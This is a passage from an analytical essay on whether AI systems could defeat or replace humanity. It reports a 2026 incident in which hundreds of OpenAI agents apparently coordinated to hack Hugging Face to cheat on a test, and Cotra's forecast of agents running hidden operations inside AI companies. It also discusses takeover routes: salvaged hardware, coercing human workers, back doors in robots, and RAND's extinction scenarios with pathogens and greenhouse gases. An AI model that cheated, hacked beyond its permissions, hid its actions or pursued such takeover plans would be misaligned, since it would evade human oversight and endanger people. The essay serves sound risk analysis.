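Cotra, whose biological anchors report supplied the inputs for Karnofsky's calculation, was one of the investigators. She wrote afterwards that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She meant how far AI behaviour had moved, not the probability of a takeover. She thought another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and she expected them to be capable of this within about six months. They could then recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the company's work. She also worried that later agents would hide their actions better, so humans might not get another warning this clear.

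Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, thought it much less significant. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the AI had not "gone rogue" but had cheated at a task it had to do. He said this on 22 July, a month before the investigators published the scale of the coordination. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, provided it didn't imply the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

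Woodward's point about motive still holds after the later findings. The agents worked together to pass a test, and nothing suggests that they shared any larger aim against humans. But Karnofsky assumes that AIs are hostile and asks what they could do. Cotra's reading is more useful on that question, because hundreds of agents organised themselves within days, and the people running them took more than a week to understand what had happened. Her forecast of what comes next is much more speculative.

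### Knowing who to fight

One reader of Karnofsky's essay expected that humans would respond to a clear warning by switching to fighting as quickly as the AIs. A takeover would be bad for almost everyone, so humans would have a stronger reason to unite than competing groups in a civil war do. The reader did not consider this a strong objection, because humanity's record of working together on global problems is far from perfect.

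People would also have to agree that AI was the attacker. In RAND's exercises on a global cyberattack, Smith and colleagues found that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Many thought current capabilities would be inadequate, and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so far. The exercises began with the attack under way, so they are better evidence about the consequences of discovering an attack late than about the chance of noticing it early.

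The same uncertainty arose in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face could tell an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it, but did not know which model the agents used. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had not yet discovered that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected its data. The two companies had little reason to distrust each other, and OpenAI had the records it needed to identify the source of the attack. Rival governments could easily take longer, and might not believe each other's answers.

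## Whether AIs could do without human labour

One objection to Karnofsky's fourth premise, that AIs could go on from a secure base to gather enough resources to win, is that they would still need human labour. Even if nobody could shut down the AIs' computers, people would have to keep them running by operating the power stations, making the chips, maintaining the cooling and replacing whatever breaks. If the AIs won and those people died or stopped working, the AIs would soon lose power too.

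In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky comes closest to addressing whether AIs could do without human labour when he asks how they can be dangerous without bodies. He answers that they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and earn money from research and trading. They could use the money to hire people who had no idea who was paying them, since an AI can sign a contract digitally and send the payment itself. He makes the same point by comparing AIs to a hostile nation on another planet, whose people would have no bodies on Earth either.

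The comparison with people on another planet is persuasive about how much harm AIs could do without bodies, through a network connection, but it leaves out their dependence on Earth's infrastructure. People on another planet would have their own farms and power stations, so they could wreck Earth's and go on living much as before, whereas the AIs would have destroyed what they run on.

### Living on salvage

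In the LessWrong comments on *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the sceptic who doubted that a hostile AI could lie low also argued that defeating humans would be pointless if the power stations then failed and all the AIs died. AIs would have to replace human workers with robots or enslave them, and even enslaving them would basically require robots. The sceptic thought that robots with a person's physical abilities were still far off and would take a long time to manufacture. Humans might be able to stop the manufacturing, and it would at least give them a warning.

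It wasn't clear to the sceptic how an AI would win even if it had taken over every computer and phone on Earth and had a magic button that killed everyone instantly. The sceptic argued that the AI would still need robots able to support the entire human economy, down to mining the materials for more robots.

Another commenter thought "entire human economy" was an overstatement, because the AI would need only enough to survive while it built up whatever it lacked. It could use existing chips until it started making its own, even if that took 30 years after the last human died. It could also use scrap metal, salvaged parts and dismantled machines for quite a while before it needed mines and smelters.

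The sceptic partly agreed but thought this underestimated the work. Robots break, so the AI would need a robot factory, and existing robots couldn't build one. It would also need robots to run power stations, drive trucks, carry petrol from strategic reserves to filling stations and search the ruins for materials, with backups of everything in case a hurricane flooded the factory. This amounts to the economy of a city after a collapse, which is much smaller than the world economy. The sceptic thought it would take at least many thousands of robots with human-like bodies, and that a million would probably be enough.

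By the end, the two held fairly similar views. If AIs can get by on salvaged equipment, they don't need chip factories right away, which are probably the hardest things to replace. They still need electricity and repairs. Two other people later argued about whether AIs could manage even those with very little equipment.

One person imagined that all humans dropped dead at once, leaving an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. The robots could build more robots from spare parts, and each extra chip and panel they scavenged could run another AI. Another person objected that the power grid would collapse within days and the generators would break within weeks or months. The first person had included the solar panel so that the AI would not need a grid, and panels can last 30 years. Once the objector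 saw this, they agreed that the AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and painfully.

The first person also thought that AIs could start with a much simpler chip industry than today's, which companies have designed to keep costs down. Machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons are far easier to build than the best current equipment and can make finer patterns. They are too slow for commercial mass production, but AIs with decades to spare could fill warehouses with them.

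The story starts the AIs with too little equipment. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, while a 400-watt rooftop panel averages well under 100 watts over a day and night. Each chip would need about ten panels and some batteries, and the largest current models need several chips just to fit in memory. A capable AI with plenty of scrap could probably solve these problems. The story also begins with everyone already dead, which is a bigger problem. Survivors could smash the panels, and two robots could hardly stop them. A few machines are much more likely to be enough for AIs to outlast humanity than to get rid of it.

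### How soon robots could do the work

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) sets a stricter test than surviving on salvage. She asks when there will be a self-sufficient AI population. The AIs in such a population, with their chips, robots, factories and power supply, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first they could fit more copies onto the same hardware by making their code more efficient. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings and power sources for the chips. They would also have to protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

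AIs need more than ability to meet this definition. They might be quite capable of running a power station through robots, but if humans still did the physical work and few robots existed, the AIs could be in trouble when the humans died.

Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. On this forecast, if a plague killed all humans in early 2036, AIs could probably carry on for centuries. Karnofsky imagined the *first* human-level AI arriving that year. Cotra expects the AI industry to automate its own production very soon after the technology allows it, with regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks adding at most a couple of years.

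Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thinks this forecast is far too fast. He and Cotra debated it in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Lee gives AI less than a 10% chance of becoming self-sufficient within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee has seen robots spread more slowly than he expected. Six years earlier, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, were bringing people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He can't say exactly why, since no major breakthrough was missing, but he suspects a mixture of maintenance, engineering and thin profits. Humanoid robots are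 much harder to build. Once someone has a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion cheap robots that are easy to repair.

Cotra replied that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. They aren't very useful yet, but she thinks this is mainly because the AI controlling them is not good enough. If she is right, once the AI improved, the supply of useful robots would grow as fast as factories could build them. Lee thinks the bodies are a problem too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. A human body can also work for decades, while a robot might go back to the factory after a week with a worn-out elbow motor.

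He therefore expects companies to prefer simpler machines that do 95 to 99% of a job, and to hire a person for the rest. Readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, have quoted an earlier passage saying that few if any robots can repair overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables. A company would be very pleased to automate 99% of its work, but AIs that had killed all the workers would have nobody to do the last 1%, and would run out of electricity if that included repairing power lines.

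Lee and Cotra also disagreed about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagined everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra expected developers to train AIs on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable. She also expected later AIs to be good at working things out from textbooks and experiments, even if they did a new job badly at first.

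Lee wasn't sure that replacing a chip factory's staff would be profitable. It would save some wages, but he guessed that most of the routine work was already automated and that staff did not limit output. Cotra answered that AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes them, can supply, so anything that helped to build and staff new factories would be worth a lot of money. Lee agreed that new factories would be profitable. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that AI production also depends on thousands of components and materials whose makers have less reason to automate. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots would learn many of the jobs involved at around the same time, just as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together.

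Cotra suggests another route that doesn't need humanoid robots. Superintelligent AIs might direct laboratory work until they had tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, though he thinks it might take decades. This route doesn't support Karnofsky's main argument, because that argument is meant to work with AIs no smarter than people.

Lee and Cotra would both watch how many humanoid robots companies build over the next few years. Lee would look especially at the robots' cost and how easy they are to repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that humans were still essential. Cotra would also track the quality of robotic hands and whether machines were taking over more of the work at TSMC and in power production. She wants someone to count how many people the AI industry needs to keep going,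 which she guesses is tens of millions today.

Lee's examples are good evidence about robots built without much help from AI, but Cotra is forecasting a different process. In another 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, she expects AIs to take over AI research first and then produce systems that learn physical skills from far less data. Her useful test of progress is how much an industry would produce if all the people left. Farming would still produce nothing, however good the tractors are. She thought AI research would probably stop within weeks. If even AI research can't yet run without people, a great deal has to go right for mines and power stations to do so within ten years, and Lee's caution seems more reasonable for complete self-sufficiency.

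### Killing everyone

Extinction is much harder to achieve than defeat in Karnofsky's sense. Vermeer, whose paper on last resorts against a rogue AI found none of them reliable, also led a 2025 RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The study examined whether AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would try. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it.

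The team judged that nuclear weapons would most likely leave survivors. The nine nuclear states have more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone, and fallout and nuclear winter would most likely not kill everyone else. The team was more worried about engineered diseases. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population, but the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone. An AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

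In the third scenario, AI arranges the manufacture of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. Producing that much gas and heating the planet would both take time, so humans should have time to respond if they understood what was happening.

Vermeer concludes that to cause human extinction, an AI would need four things: the aim of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and a way to keep operating without people. If the AI used pathogens, the last would be a serious obstacle. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's finding that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would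 then lose power while the survivors were still in hiding.

Greenhouse gases, however, stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so they would keep heating the planet after the AI had stopped running. Vermeer thinks an AI would have to keep working to kill the remaining people after society began to collapse, but if it had already released enough gas, it would probably have nothing left to do. Its need for power stations would then give it no reason to hold back, unless it cared about its own survival, as Karnofsky's AIs would because they want to win and run the world.

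The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) objects that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, with 9 million people, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam, which by the Observatory's figures killed 1,150, or about 0.01% of the population. If AIs gained control in a similar way, they could then take as long as they liked to kill everyone. The example makes conquest look too easy, since the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, and AIs would have to make an equally convincing threat. But the Observatory is right that killing everyone and ruling everyone are separate problems. Vermeer's finding that humans are too dispersed to kill easily is little evidence on whether AIs could control the places where most of them live.

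### Whether people could refuse

Karnofsky counts enslavement as defeat, so AIs could win while they still needed human workers. Cotra finds it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep firm control while people did important physical tasks. In their debate, Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a whole society by giving orders to people wearing cameras and earpieces. He thought this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, but hoped that people would not put up with it.

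The need for human labour protects people only if they can refuse to work. Slaveholders in the Caribbean depended almost completely on enslaved workers, yet used armed men to force them to work for generations. But without robots, AIs would need a great many human collaborators to do the same, which is why the sceptic on LessWrong thought that enslaving people would require robots too.

The number of human workers the AIs need matters a lot. Lee thought it would be far more than thousands, because the jobs are scattered around the world and someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile when its machines fail. The AIs would find it hard to guard or bribe tens of millions of people in so many places. Cotra thought a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots, and that a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could then make a takeover possible. If she is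 right, the AIs could take over even if everyone else refused to work.

Refusing would also harm people. A power station that supplies a data centre may supply hospitals and water pumps too, and as Vermeer found with the Internet, shutting off what AIs use can badly damage services people rely on. Humans lived without electricity for most of history, but eight billion of them probably couldn't. AIs can't run without it at all, though a few with their own solar panels might last longer than a government could leave its cities without power. Humans may also come to depend on AI to make decisions. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes work by Boudreaux and Moon on how AI could gradually erode people's ability to decide for themselves. That would not be defeat as Karnofsky defines it, but it would make a refusal harder to organise.

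AIs that depended on humans would also have a good reason to wait. Meanwhile, companies would build robots to meet demand, so the mass production that the LessWrong sceptic expected to serve as a warning might look like ordinary economic growth. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could help design the robots and leave back doors in them. RAND says that millions of robots in general use could be "a software update away" from serving hostile AIs, although it expects the robots' benefits to outweigh the risks in most settings.

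Human conquerors have often kept defeated people alive for their labour. A LessWrong commenter who made this point thought AIs would soon have no such reason to keep humans alive. If so, people enslaved by AIs would be safe from extinction only until robots could do their jobs.
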